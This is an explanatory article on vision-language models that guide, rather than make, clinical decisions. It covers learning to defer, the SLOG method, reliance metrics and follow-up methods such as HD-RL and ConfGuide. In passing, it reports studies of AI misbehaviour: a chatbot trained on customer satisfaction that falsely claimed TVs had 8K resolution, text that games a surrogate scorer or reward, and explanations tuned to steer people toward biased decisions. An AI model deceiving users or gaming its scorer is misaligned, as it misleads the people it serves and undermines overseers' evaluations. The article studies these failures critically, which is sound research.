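# Vision-Language Models That Guide Human Decision Makers, and Who Leads the Decision

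## What does it mean for a model to guide a decision instead of making it?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a chest X-ray, it can draft a radiology report, answer a question about the image, or describe what the image shows. Most research on how such models help people decide comes from medical imaging, where the help takes two forms. A recommendation is the model's own answer to the question the doctor has to decide. Guidance is any information about the case meant to help the doctor decide it, and it need not contain an answer. Learning to guide means training or designing a model to supply guidance while a person makes every decision. The person is then formally in charge, but it is harder to tell whether they also lead the decision in practice.

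### One X-ray, four arrangements

Suppose a hospital takes a chest X-ray of a man with a cough, and the question is whether his heart is enlarged (cardiomegaly).

The hospital could let the model decide, in which case the model classifies the image and the report goes out without a doctor looking at it. This already exists in a limited form, as the company Oxipit holds a European certification for software that on its own reports X-rays showing no abnormality (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*). This would be illegal in the United Kingdom, where the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report.

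The model could instead make a recommendation. For example, it outputs "cardiomegaly present", and a doctor accepts or rejects that. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, describe this as probably the simplest and most widely used way to combine a human and a model. Sometimes the recommendation is a whole report. In the hospital workflow described in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a model drafts the report and radiologists paste it into their own system, where they can edit it. Sending the image, generating the text and pasting it takes about three seconds.

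A third possibility is that the model passes the case to a doctor. Some rule marks this X-ray as one the model should not answer, and the doctor reads it without help.

The model can also describe the relevant features and leave the decision to the doctor. It might write, "The heart shadow spans slightly more than half the width of the chest. The lungs are clear." Radiologists commonly treat half the chest width as the upper limit for a normal heart, so this description is close to a recommendation to diagnose an enlarged heart.

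### How the models and the routing rules work

A medical vision-language model typically joins an image module to a language module (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*). In a report generator, the image module turns the X-ray into numbers that represent its visual features, and the language module uses those features at each step as it writes the report piece by piece. Newer systems often connect the image module to a general large language model through a small adapter. Both kinds learn from paired examples, such as hundreds of thousands of X-rays, each with the report a radiologist wrote for it. The resulting text is usually fluent, but it can include findings that are absent from the image (hallucinations) and omit findings that are present.

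Learning to defer is the technical name for training a system to send each case either to the model or to a person, who then decides it alone. It does not require a vision-language model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced it with two components. A predictor estimates the answer. A routing rule determines whether that estimate stands or the case goes to the person. Training minimises the errors of the whole system, so that each case contributes

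(1 − s) × (the model's loss) + s × (the person's loss),

where the loss measures how wrong an answer is, and s is 0 if the model answers and 1 if it passes. Older methods put a fixed penalty where the person's loss now stands, and so took no account of how good the person was at a given kind of case.

The difference matters when the model and the person share a weakness. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the unpigmented kind. An older system would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) state in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that, when all errors are equally serious, the ideal rule is to pass a case to the person exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. If that answer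 has a 70% chance of being right, the case goes to a doctor who gets 85% of such cases right, but stays with the model if the doctor gets only 60% right.

### The case against splitting the work

Learning to defer assigns each case to one decision maker. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini objected to that division in a 2023 workshop paper, *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, and proposed learning to guide instead. Banerjee, Teso and colleagues developed the argument in a longer paper, *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models* (2024, last revised in March 2026).

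One objection is that a doctor who sees the model's answer may let a wrong one through. The first information people receive influences their later judgement (anchoring), and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it (automation bias). Human oversight would then be only nominal. The other objection is that the doctor gets no help from the model on the cases it passes on, which are typically the hardest.

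In the scheme of Madras and colleagues, the model's answer becomes the system's output, so there is no reviewing doctor who could over-rely on it. Those cases have no human oversight, which may be worse, but it is a different fault. Automation bias becomes possible once a law or a hospital requires a signature on the model's answers, as British law does, because the "easy" cases then become recommendations. Banerjee and colleagues also cite earlier research for these biases, and none of their own experiments measures over-reliance.

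A good routing rule is supposed to send doctors the cases they handle better than the model does, whereas the complaint about hard cases assumes that what is hard for the model is also hard for the doctor. The worry still has a practical basis. Nash and colleagues expect that radiologists who no longer see normal X-rays would face a more difficult mix of cases, with more fatigue and a higher risk of error, and might lose their sense of what normal looks like. These are clinicians' forecasts, not measurements. One way to answer the complaint and keep routing is to attach guidance to some of the cases that go to the doctor, as *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) does.

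A stronger reason for keeping the person on every case is that the routing rule must identify where the doctor is better than the model. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this requirement grows with the doctor's expertise, and that the system cannot meet it when the doctor relies on information missing from its inputs, such as years of acquaintance with the patient. Learning to guide removes the need to predict when that knowledge will matter, because the doctor sees every case.

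A model that guides decisions instead of making them leaves more work for people. Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and Nash and colleagues cite an estimate of 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. A model that decided the normal cases by itself would shorten that queue, but one that only guides still leaves every X-ray for a doctor to read, and saves time only if its guidance makes each reading quicker. Banerjee and colleagues aim their proposal at high-stakes decisions, where they think a person has to remain in control anyway.

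### Five properties

Banerjee and colleagues set out what they want from a human and a model working together, and what they want from the guidance:

- Complementarity: on average, the pair decides better than either would alone, or equally well with less mental effort.
- Synergy: the pair does so on the individual case, by combining what each contributes to it.
- Reliability: the pair's decisions are more dependable than those of either member.
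- Interpretability: the particular expert who receives the guidance can understand it.
- Informativeness: the guidance bears on the decision at hand.

A doctor and a model can have complementarity without synergy. Suppose each gets 80 of the same 100 X-rays right, and they err on different ones. A perfect routing rule would send each X-ray to whichever of them would get it right, so the pair would score 100. Their complementarity would be complete, but there would be no synergy because each decision would draw on only one of them. The paper identifies this as the gap in learning to defer.

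Their argument for guidance is that if the doctor understands the text and the text picks out what matters for the decision, individual decisions should improve, and so should the average. Understanding the text should also help the doctor judge how far to trust it. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about how doctors behave, so confirming it requires testing it with doctors.

The paper also claims that learning to guide prevents automation bias "by construction", since the human takes every decision. This does not follow, because the design guarantees only that every decision passes through a person, not that the person does more than copy the guidance. In the paper's chest X-ray task, the doctor decides which of 14 findings apply, and the guidance is a text that may name those same findings. A doctor can accept a false sentence about fluid around the lungs as readily as a false diagnosis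 of it. The paper partly concedes this when it suggests filtering out guidance about which the model is uncertain, to prevent over-reliance.

### Following advice and relying on it appropriately

Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments that measured such behaviour. In its simplest form the scheme has four cells:

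| | Person follows the model | Person rejects the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

How often people follow the model is therefore a poor guide to how well they use it. Take 100 X-rays and a yes-or-no question, with a model that is right on 80 of them. Two groups of doctors each follow it 80 times:

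| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a right answer | 78 | 64 |
| Rejects a right answer | 2 | 16 |
| Follows a wrong answer | 2 | 16 |
| Rejects a wrong answer | 18 | 4 |
| Correct final decisions | 96 | 68 |

Group A tells good advice from bad. Group B follows four in five of the model's answers whether they are right or wrong, so it makes fewer correct decisions than the 80 the model would have made alone. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that how often people follow advice determines only a range of possible accuracy. In this example, the range is 60 to 100 correct decisions.

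The four cells don't show whether a doctor who agrees with the model would have reached the same view without it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the final decision matches the model's recommendation when the human's own recommendation was different. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a related measure, the share of cases in which people change their first answer to adopt the advice. Both measures require a record of what the person thought beforehand, which is why 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis had people answer once before they saw the advice. The results may not carry over to hospitals, because hospitals do not always work in that order and because 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices.

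Grading reliance by outcome can also be unfair. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) imagines a person who is right 60% of the time and a model that is right 99.999% of the time. Following that model is sensible, yet the table classes it as over-reliance in the rare case where the model is wrong. Grading by outcome works for counting errors across many cases, but it is a poor way to judge whether a person acted reasonably in a single case.

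The table is harder to apply to guidance than to recommendations. If the text contains no answer, the person has nothing to follow or reject. A researcher then has to check whether the person adopted particular false statements from the text, or compare the final decisions with an unaided baseline (the results of the same kind of decision maker without guidance).

### Precision, recall and F1

Studies of guidance usually score the final decisions with three numbers. In one test by Banerjee and colleagues, a lung specialist with three years of clinical experience assessed machine-written guidance for 55 cases. The specialist marked cardiomegaly as present in 25 cases, of which 8 were correct and 17 were false positives, and missed 2 cases that did have it.

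Precision is the share of reported findings that are real (8 of 25, or 32%). Recall is the share of real findings that the person reported (8 of 10, or 80%). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 45.7%. An ordinary average would give 56%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, so nobody can get a high F1 by reporting everything or almost nothing.

Accuracy would be misleading here. The specialist's labels were correct on 36 of the 55 cases, about 65%. Writing "no cardiomegaly" every time would have scored 82% but found none of the ten enlarged hearts. F1 has a weakness too, since it weights false alarms and missed findings equally, and few doctors would consider them equally bad.

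Researchers average F1 over several findings in two ways. Micro F1 pools the counts for all findings before computing the score, so common findings affect it most. Macro F1 averages the separate scores for each finding, so rare findings count as much as common ones. Over all 14 findings in this test, micro F1 was 31.8% and macro F1 was 25.3%. The test compared two sets of guidance without an unaided baseline, so these scores cannot show whether guidance was better than none. A real doctor supplied the labels in this test, whereas the paper's main experiments used a second model to simulate the human decision maker.

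### Three senses of leading a decision

"The doctor decides" can be true in one respect and false in another.

Whether a model guides a decision or makes it depends partly on who judges first, because the first judgment anchors the final one. A worker interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI in several workplaces, said, "The AI recommendation becomes the starting point." The person can judge first instead. In a radiology experiment in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), some participants recorded a provisional answer before they saw the model's. They agreed with the model less often than the other participants did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

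Another issue is who selects what the person looks at. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can redistribute a person's attention and confidence while the person remains responsible for the final decision. Learning to guide deliberately gives the model part of this selection. Banerjee and colleagues want the model to report the aspects of an image that matter most for the decision, "possibly overlooking less important details". For the man with the cough, the model might write two accurate sentences about his heart and none about a small shadow in his lung, so the doctor would judge freely but on a question the model had narrowed.

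The last is who answers for the outcome. Nash and colleagues note that the instructions for commercial radiology software typically make the health professional responsible for every resulting decision, and that no established framework settles who is accountable when software issues a report on its own. People can be answerable for a decision without having had much say in it. In the finance jobs that *From Tool to Agent* covers, the system had authority over the decision, and the workers had to explain it to the customer.

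## How is a vision-language model trained to give guidance?

A report generator normally learns to reproduce what radiologists wrote. At each step it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word. Its loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the radiologist used, averaged over the report. A word the model gave a 90% chance adds about 0.11, and a word it gave a 10% chance adds 2.30. All words count equally in this average, although most of them don't affect the diagnosis. For the man with the cough, a fluent report that omits the one phrase about his enlarged heart could still have a low loss.

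One remedy is to reward the model for diagnostically accurate reports. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) does this and gives extra weight to the distinctive words in each report, but nobody checks what a doctor does with the report. SLOG, Banerjee and colleagues' method for putting learning to guide into practice, instead rates the decisions that someone makes after reading the text.

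### SLOG step by step

1. Train a captioning model on images paired with descriptions. No decision task comes in yet.
2. Take a small part of the training data, and have a decision maker decide each case with the image and a text in front of them. Score each decision 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With 14 possible findings, one X-ray yields 14 of these quality ratings.
3. Train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the ratings from the image and the text. A doctor cannot review every draft that a model writes during training, but the surrogate can score as many as training requires.
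4. Freeze the surrogate and fine-tune the captioning model on the whole training set, so that its text stays close to the reference descriptions and also gets a high score from the surrogate. The part of the model that processes the image stays frozen too, so only the writing changes.

In the 2023 workshop paper, Banerjee and colleagues planned for the expert to score how useful each text was. Their method refitted the surrogate after every round of fine-tuning, because each round shifted the model's internal representation of its text. They tested only the surrogate, on scores they computed from the labels in existing reports. The current version uses ratings of decisions instead, so the expert needs no opinion about what good guidance looks like. It also fits the surrogate only once, so the surrogate keeps scoring a model whose writing has changed since the ratings were collected.

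SLOG has two loss functions. The first trains the surrogate. For one X-ray with 14 findings it is

−(1/14) × Σ [q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

where the sum runs over the findings, q is 1 if the decision on that finding was right and 0 if it was wrong, and p is the surrogate's estimate of the chance that it was right. If the surrogate gives a decision an 80% chance of being right, that finding contributes 0.22 when the decision was right and 1.61 when it was wrong.

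The second loss fine-tunes the captioning model:

text loss − λ × surrogate score.

The text loss is the cross-entropy described above, and it keeps the output close to what a radiologist would write about the image. The surrogate score is the predicted quality of the decisions that the text would lead to. Training minimises the whole expression, so the minus sign means that a higher score lowers the loss. A larger λ gives the score more weight relative to resemblance to the reference text. At λ = 0, the expression reduces to ordinary fine-tuning, which the experiments use for comparison.

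In an invented example, a batch contains two X-rays. For the man with the cough, the text loss is 1.40, and the surrogate score is 0.30 because the draft doesn't mention his enlarged heart. For a woman with clear lungs, they are 1.00 and 0.70. The averages are 1.20 and 0.50. The model could be changed in two ways. Change A brings the stock phrases in the man's report closer to the radiologist's wording, which lowers his text loss to 1.20 and leaves his score unchanged. Change B adds a sentence about his enlarged heart, which raises his score to 0.90. It also raises his text loss to 1.50, because the radiologist mentioned the heart only in the report's conclusion, which the model does not learn to copy.

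| | Mean text loss | Mean score | Loss at λ = 0 | Loss at λ = 0.01 | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.195 | 0.70 | −3.80 |
| Change A | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.095 | 0.60 | −3.90 |
| Change B | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.242 | 0.45 | −6.75 |

Ordinary fine-tuning ranks A above B. At λ = 1 or λ = 10, B ranks higher. At λ = 0.01, the score has too little weight to change the order, although it could still decide between two drafts with nearly equal text losses. Real training makes many small adjustments rather than choosing between two finished drafts, but λ affects the direction of those adjustments in the same way.

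### The difference from reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers usually fit a language model to people's preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model to produce outputs with higher predicted rewards. SLOG's surrogate plays the role of the reward model. Banerjee and colleagues describe SLOG as a variant of RLHF, but they drop the reinforcement learning for efficiency. Because the surrogate is a neural network, training can pass the error signal back through it directly to the captioning model.

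The more important difference is in what gets rated. Standard RLHF rewards text that people like, which can include text that leads them into bad decisions. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with shopping chatbots, using a large language model to play the customer. A chatbot trained on the customer's satisfaction at the end of the chat falsely told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the sets on offer had 8K resolution. During training, satisfaction rose while the average real value of the purchases fell below zero. When the simulated customer saw the result of the purchase before rating the chat, both satisfaction and real value rose. The results of a study with human users also favoured this version.

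SLOG's ratings are the second kind because they record whether the decision was right. This protects against guidance that only sounds helpful, as long as the decisions come from someone who behaves like the eventual reader.

### Coloured shapes

Banerjee and colleagues first tested SLOG on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of spheres, cubes and cylinders. They wrote six rules, such as that the picture contains "one large green sphere or one small rubber cube", and the task was to decide which rules a picture satisfies. Instead of a human, a classifier that saw the picture and the caption made the decisions that the surrogate learned from. They set λ to 1.

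For the final scores, a simple program searched each caption for phrases such as "a large red sphere" and worked out which rules were satisfied. Neither a human nor the simulated decision maker made any decisions at this stage. Macro F1 over the six rules was 94.4% for the pretrained model, 94.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 96.9% with SLOG.

The program applies the rules mechanically, so these scores depend only on whether the caption lists the right objects. SLOG's captions did this better than the other models' captions and overlapped more with the reference captions. This suggests that the surrogate mostly provided extra correction about what is in the picture. It is weaker evidence that the model learned to pick out what matters for a decision, because a complete and accurate caption would score perfectly on all six rules without selecting anything.

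### Chest X-rays and a simulated doctor

The main experiment used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 377,000 chest X-ray images and 228,000 reports. A report has a findings section, which describes what is visible, and an impression, which gives the radiologist's opinion of what it means. Banerjee and colleagues kept the reports that had both, which left 125,417 for training and 1,624 for testing. The captioning models write findings. The decision is which of 14 labels apply, and it counts as correct if it matches the labels a program extracted from the earlier radiologist's impression.

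The ratings came from a classifier called HumanProxy rather than from doctors. It received the X-ray and a text and marked each of the 14 labels as present, absent or unclear. HumanProxy was trained on 10% of the training data, and the surrogate learned from its right and wrong answers on the same 10%. The researchers rotated through five parts of this data so that HumanProxy never produced ratings for cases it had trained on. HumanProxy labeled some cases using the radiologists' findings and others using machine-written ones, which gave the surrogate examples of both.

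They applied SLOG to three report generators: R2Gen (2020), its successor R2GenCMN (2022) and R2GenMamba (2025). Micro F1 of the simulated doctor's decisions was as follows:

| Source of the guidance | Pretrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | SLOG | SLOG's gain over ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | 32.2% | 32.6% | 33.9% | 1.4 points |
| R2GenCMN | 29.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% | 0.7 points |
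| R2GenMamba | 29.7% | 31.0% | 32.9% | 1.9 points |

The last column is the fair measure of SLOG because it compares SLOG with ordinary fine-tuning, which gives the model the same amount of extra training without the surrogate. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 1.8 of the 2.5 points gained by R2GenCMN. The remaining gains are small and come without margins of error, but they all go in the same direction. The ranking also stayed the same when the researchers rescored everything with CheXbert, a different labelling program, with SLOG ahead of ordinary fine-tuning by 1.0 to 6.6 points. SLOG's macro F1 was 1.0 to 2.5 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

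All of these scores are low. With SLOG's best text, about a third of the findings that HumanProxy reported were real, and it reported about a third of the real ones. It detected fewer than 1% of the pneumonia cases and none of the fractures. The comparison also covers only three sets of machine-written text. There is no score for HumanProxy working from the X-ray alone, so the guidance could have made the simulated doctor less accurate.

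The researchers then checked how many ratings SLOG needs, using R2GenCMN:

| Training data with ratings | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| 1% | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| 5% | 32.1% | 20.1% |
| 10% | 32.0% | 20.3% |

One percent is roughly 1,250 reports, which a few doctors could rate. If the result holds for human ratings, collecting them would not be the main obstacle to using SLOG. A flat curve can also mean that the surrogate contributes little however well it is trained, which is a real possibility for R2GenCMN. For each model, λ was set to the value with the best validation score, which was 0.01 for R2GenCMN and 10 for R2Gen. R2GenCMN's surrogate score was about 2, so the second term changed the loss by only about 0.02. Because the two values of λ differ a thousandfold, anyone who applies SLOG to a new model has to search for λ again.

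### Old base models and the attempt with LLaVA

SLOG refines a model that can already do the task reasonably well. All three report generators are specialised systems, small by current standards, and the oldest dates from 2020. Banerjee and colleagues also tried LLaVA, an early general-purpose vision-language model. Its micro F1 before any fine-tuning was 13.7%, less than half that of the specialised models. They did not pursue it further, explaining that SLOG "cannot dramatically improve the performance of the pretrained model".

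SLOG is therefore untested on the large general models that most people would now use. The LLaVA figure is weak evidence about them because it comes from one early model with no medical training. A stronger base model might write guidance that needs less correction from the surrogate, or it might respond better to the surrogate because it can express more of what it detects.

### One pulmonologist

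The only human decisions in the paper come from the lung specialist whose results on enlarged hearts served above to explain F1. The specialist assessed guidance for 55 cases from R2GenCMN with ordinary fine-tuning and for the same 55 cases from R2GenCMN with SLOG. The texts came in random order, with no indication of which model had written them. The researchers selected cases so that the rarer findings would appear. The totals over 14 labels and 55 cases (770 labels) were:

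| | Ordinary fine-tuning | SLOG |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings reported (true positives) | 36 | 46 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 108 | 143 |
| Real findings missed | 64 | 54 |
| Wrong labels in total | 172 | 197 |
| Precision | 25.0% | 24.3% |
| Recall | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Micro F1 | 29.5% | 31.8% |

With SLOG's text, the specialist caught ten more real findings but raised 35 more false alarms. F1 rose even though the specialist got 25 more labels wrong overall. Banerjee and colleagues reply that medicine often treats over-detection as less risky than a missed disease. That is fair for a single dangerous finding, but less convincing as a defence of guidance that leads to three false alarms for every real finding, because each false alarm can mean another scan or a worried patient. The reference labels marked nine X-rays as having no finding. The specialist recognised four of these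 with the rival's text and only one with SLOG's.

The uncertainty is large. For an enlarged heart, F1 was 32.3% with the rival (95% interval 8.7% to 51.9%) and 45.7% with SLOG (22.8% to 63.2%), and the intervals mostly overlap. For fluid around the lungs, F1 was higher with the rival, at 64.5% compared with 52.9% for SLOG.

The paper doesn't say whether the specialist could see the X-rays. If the specialist had only the text, the test measured how well a doctor can recover a diagnosis from a description, which is a different task from reading an image with help. Either way, the test supports the claim that SLOG's text led this doctor to report more findings, both real and false. The test has no baseline for the doctor working without help, and it cannot show whether other doctors would respond the same way or how often this one spotted and rejected a false statement.

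### Text that suits the scorer

Fine-tuning pushes the text towards whatever the surrogate scores highly, even when the surrogate is wrong. Banerjee and colleagues recognise this danger and rely on the text loss to limit it. As evidence that this works, they report that SLOG's text overlaps with the radiologists' wording about as much as the other models' text does. Word overlap is a weak check, because deleting "no" from "no pleural effusion" reverses the finding but hardly changes the overlap.

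Their own results also show that the surrogate's score is a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, SLOG raised the score for R2GenMamba only from 2.11 to 2.12, yet that model had the largest gain in micro F1. For R2GenCMN the score rose from 1.85 to 2.02 and the gain was the smallest. (Scores above 1 cannot be average probabilities, so they are comparable only within one model.)

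Another problem is that the X-ray experiment used HumanProxy's decisions both to teach the surrogate what good guidance is and to test the result. The surrogate also has the same architecture as HumanProxy. If HumanProxy reacts to a certain phrase in a way no doctor would, SLOG can learn to use that phrase, and the test will show an improvement.

Training against another automatic score has already gone wrong in radiology. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four rewards for a newer chest X-ray model. Training on three of them improved every measure of report quality. Training on the fourth, which compares the clinical facts in the generated report with those in the reference, improved only its own score and produced very short reports. This failure was visible on the other measures, and the equivalent check for SLOG would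 be a test with people.

### Training on decisions that people made

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, but with text instead of images. Their method, HD-RL, has nearly the same structure as SLOG but starts from real human decisions. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI model wrote a short social media post. The guidance was a few bullet points that began "Look for" and named features of the post without giving a verdict.

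The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw posts together with guidance from three leading language models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then trained small neural networks to predict, from the post and the guidance, how likely people were to answer "AI". This simulator serves the same purpose as SLOG's surrogate. Its predictions became much worse when the guidance was removed from its input, so it had learned something about how guidance changes people's answers, not only which posts are hard.

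The reward for a piece of guidance is log q, where q is the simulator's predicted probability that a person decides correctly. Raising q from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12, so training concentrates on improving guidance that would mislead most readers. As in SLOG, a second term limits how far the model drifts from its original way of writing, and a small penalty discourages length.

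In the final experiment, 1,277 new participants made 14,789 decisions about posts that had played no part in training:

| Guidance shown | Estimated accuracy of people's decisions |
|---|---|
| None (unaided baseline) | 50.2% |
| From the same model without training | 51.2% |
| From a model trained on a language model's decisions | 55.2% |
| From HD-RL | 63.8% |

In the third row, the most instructive for SLOG, Shu and colleagues kept their method unchanged but had a language model play the participants, and most of the benefit disappeared. With the same guidance, the language model was right 76.4% of the time and people were right 51.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise AI-written text without help. A stand-in with abilities that people lack is a poor basis for choosing the guidance they need. HumanProxy raises a similar concern, because it learned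 its task from thousands of labelled X-rays and nobody has compared its reactions to guidance with a doctor's.

They also tried the two obvious alternatives. One was RLHF, using 18,891 human choices between pieces of guidance. People preferred the RLHF guidance to the untrained model's 62.2% of the time, but those who used it made the right decision only 54.3% of the time. The other alternative rewarded the model for its own correct answers. That model was 85.6% accurate by itself, but people who read its guidance were only 54.7% accurate.

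HD-RL also directly measures how far guidance can suit the scorer rather than people. For guidance from the model trained on simulated participants, the simulator predicted that people would be right 55.1% of the time, which matched the actual result. For guidance trained against the simulator itself, it predicted 71.2%, but people were right 63.7% of the time. Most of the apparent gain was therefore real, and the rest was an artefact of optimising against the simulator, but finding the proportion required testing the guidance with people. SLOG's X-ray results have not been corrected in a comparable way.

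These findings may not carry over to hospitals. The participants were unpaid volunteers on a public website, and untrained people do no better than chance at the task, so good hints had plenty of room to help. The conditions also did not all run over the same period, which weakens the random assignment. A second task, guessing a US politician's party from a speech, gave a similar result (61.7% with HD-RL against 50.7% unaided), but it also involved non-experts and text.

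For AI-written posts, 81.4% of HD-RL's guidance pointed to features that suggest an AI author, compared with under 40% for the other methods, according to a language model that classified the guidance. This matters for who leads the decision, because a reward for correct human decisions favours guidance that implies the correct answer, even when the format forbids stating it.

### Rewarding what a recommendation leaves out

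Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, chose a different target. They assume that the decision maker already has a recommendation, and they train a language model to extract facts from accompanying text that the recommendation does not reflect. The reward is

(payoff of the best decision given the recommendation and the facts) − (payoff of the best decision given the recommendation alone).

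If an ideal decision maker would be right in 70% of cases with the recommendation alone and in 78% with the facts added, the reward for the facts is 8 points. A relevant fact that the recommendation already takes into account earns nothing, which discourages the model from repeating what the person has been told. The reward does not include human reactions, so the model cannot learn to exploit them, but the reward also assumes a reader who weighs evidence perfectly.

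Despite that assumption, the method helped people. In an experiment, 232 participants judged whether conversations were toxic. Their accuracy was 49.8% with the recommendation alone and 60.9% with the extracted facts added. When they received a stronger model's prediction instead of the facts, accuracy was 48.2%, although that prediction contained at least as much useful information. Guo and colleagues also applied the method to heart disease, where it drew facts from radiologists' reports to supplement an image model's prediction. A cardiologist and an internist reviewed a few cases and found most of the facts relevant, though the cardiologist noticed that the method had missed one patient's history of heart problems. This part of the study collected opinions about the facts and did not measure diagnoses.

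### Who sets the target

A method that can train guidance to lead people to correct decisions can also train it to lead them to other ones. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, demonstrated this with explanations that show how much each feature of a case supposedly contributed to a model's recommendation. They fitted a small network to people's past decisions, then adjusted the explanations until the network predicted that people would give the answer the researchers wanted. They started from random numbers and made the adjustments without consulting the model that the explanations were supposed to explain. Their only constraint was that each explanation had to support the model's recommendation overall.

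When the target was the correct answer, the altered explanations improved people's decisions in most of the four tasks. When the target was a biased answer, such as a high income for every man and a low income for every woman, people's decisions became significantly less fair. In both cases, participants generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations. In SLOG, the target is a set of labels taken from other radiologists' reports, and the doctor who reads the guidance does not help choose those labels.

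## Can a model give guidance without being trained for it?

SLOG needs a set of rated decisions and a round of fine-tuning for every model it improves. Two later projects by largely the same researchers give existing models written instructions instead. This makes guidance easier to set up, but it also means nothing in the system learns from the decisions people make with it.

### MedGellan: guidance from patient records

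*Medgellan* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model summarises a patient's records and another names the diagnoses. The first model, Llama 3 70B, reads the triage note that staff write when the patient reaches the emergency department, and forms a first suspicion. It then reads the radiologist's report on the chest X-ray, revises the suspicion, and writes guidance with confidence levels such as "high likelihood of X". Its instructions forbid it from giving a final diagnosis. The researchers call this method Bayesian-inspired because new evidence updates an earlier belief, but the model updates it in words and calculates no probabilities.

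The second model plays the physician. It sees only the guidance and predicts ICD-10 codes, the international codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses. The test covered 1,366 hospital admissions. It used text only, without the X-rays themselves, and no human physician took part. Micro F1 for the broadest level of codes, such as all diseases of the circulatory system, was as follows:

| Simulated physician | Triage note | Triage note and X-ray report | Guidance only |
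|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 36% | 31% | 42% |
| Qwen2 72B | 36% | 36% | 40% |

Guidance also gave the best F1 at the next, narrower level of codes, although the highest score was only 22%. The improvement came from recall. With Llama 3 70B as the physician, guidance raised recall from 27% with the full records to 40%, but lowered precision from 72% to 65%.

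The middle column makes these gains hard to apply to doctors. Three of the four simulated physicians did worse when they received the X-ray report as well as the triage note, and the fourth did no better. A doctor is unlikely to diagnose worse after reading the report, so these models probably handled raw records badly, and the guidance may have helped by organizing them. Llama 3 70B also gained 11 points from guidance it had written itself from the same records. That guidance added no new facts about the patient, so it most likely helped because the model had worked through the records in writing before naming any codes, whereas doctors already reason through a case before they diagnose it.

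MedGellan also gives the guiding model a lot of control. The physician has neither the triage note nor the report, so they cannot find a symptom that the guidance omits.

### ConfGuide step by step

*Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConfGuide, which again uses chest X-rays and lets the decision maker see the image. Guidance that covers every possible outcome is hard to digest, so ConfGuide first narrows the list of findings and then writes only about those that remain.

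1. A classifier gives each of 14 findings a score between 0 and 1. This classifier, CheXzero, comes from Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*. It learned from 377,110 X-rays which radiology report belongs to which image, without any labels. To score a finding, it compares how well the image fits a phrase such as "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and how well it fits "no consolidation".
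2. A threshold divides the findings into flagged and dropped. The same threshold applies to all 14. A statistical procedure called conformal risk control sets it, using X-rays whose true findings are known.
3. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical vision-language model, looks at the X-ray and writes two or three sentences for each flagged finding and two or three against it.
4. The decision maker sees the X-ray and the arguments, and accepts or rejects each flagged finding. Dropped findings count as absent.

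For one X-ray flagged for an enlarged heart, MedGemma's argument in favour was that the heart shadow looked enlarged, particularly at its right border. Its argument against was that an X-ray taken from front to back magnifies the heart, and that the patient's rotation or fat in the middle of the chest could explain the width. The model's instructions included the direction of the X-ray. They also prohibited inventing arguments for a side that the image doesn't support, and required any alternative explanation to be specific.

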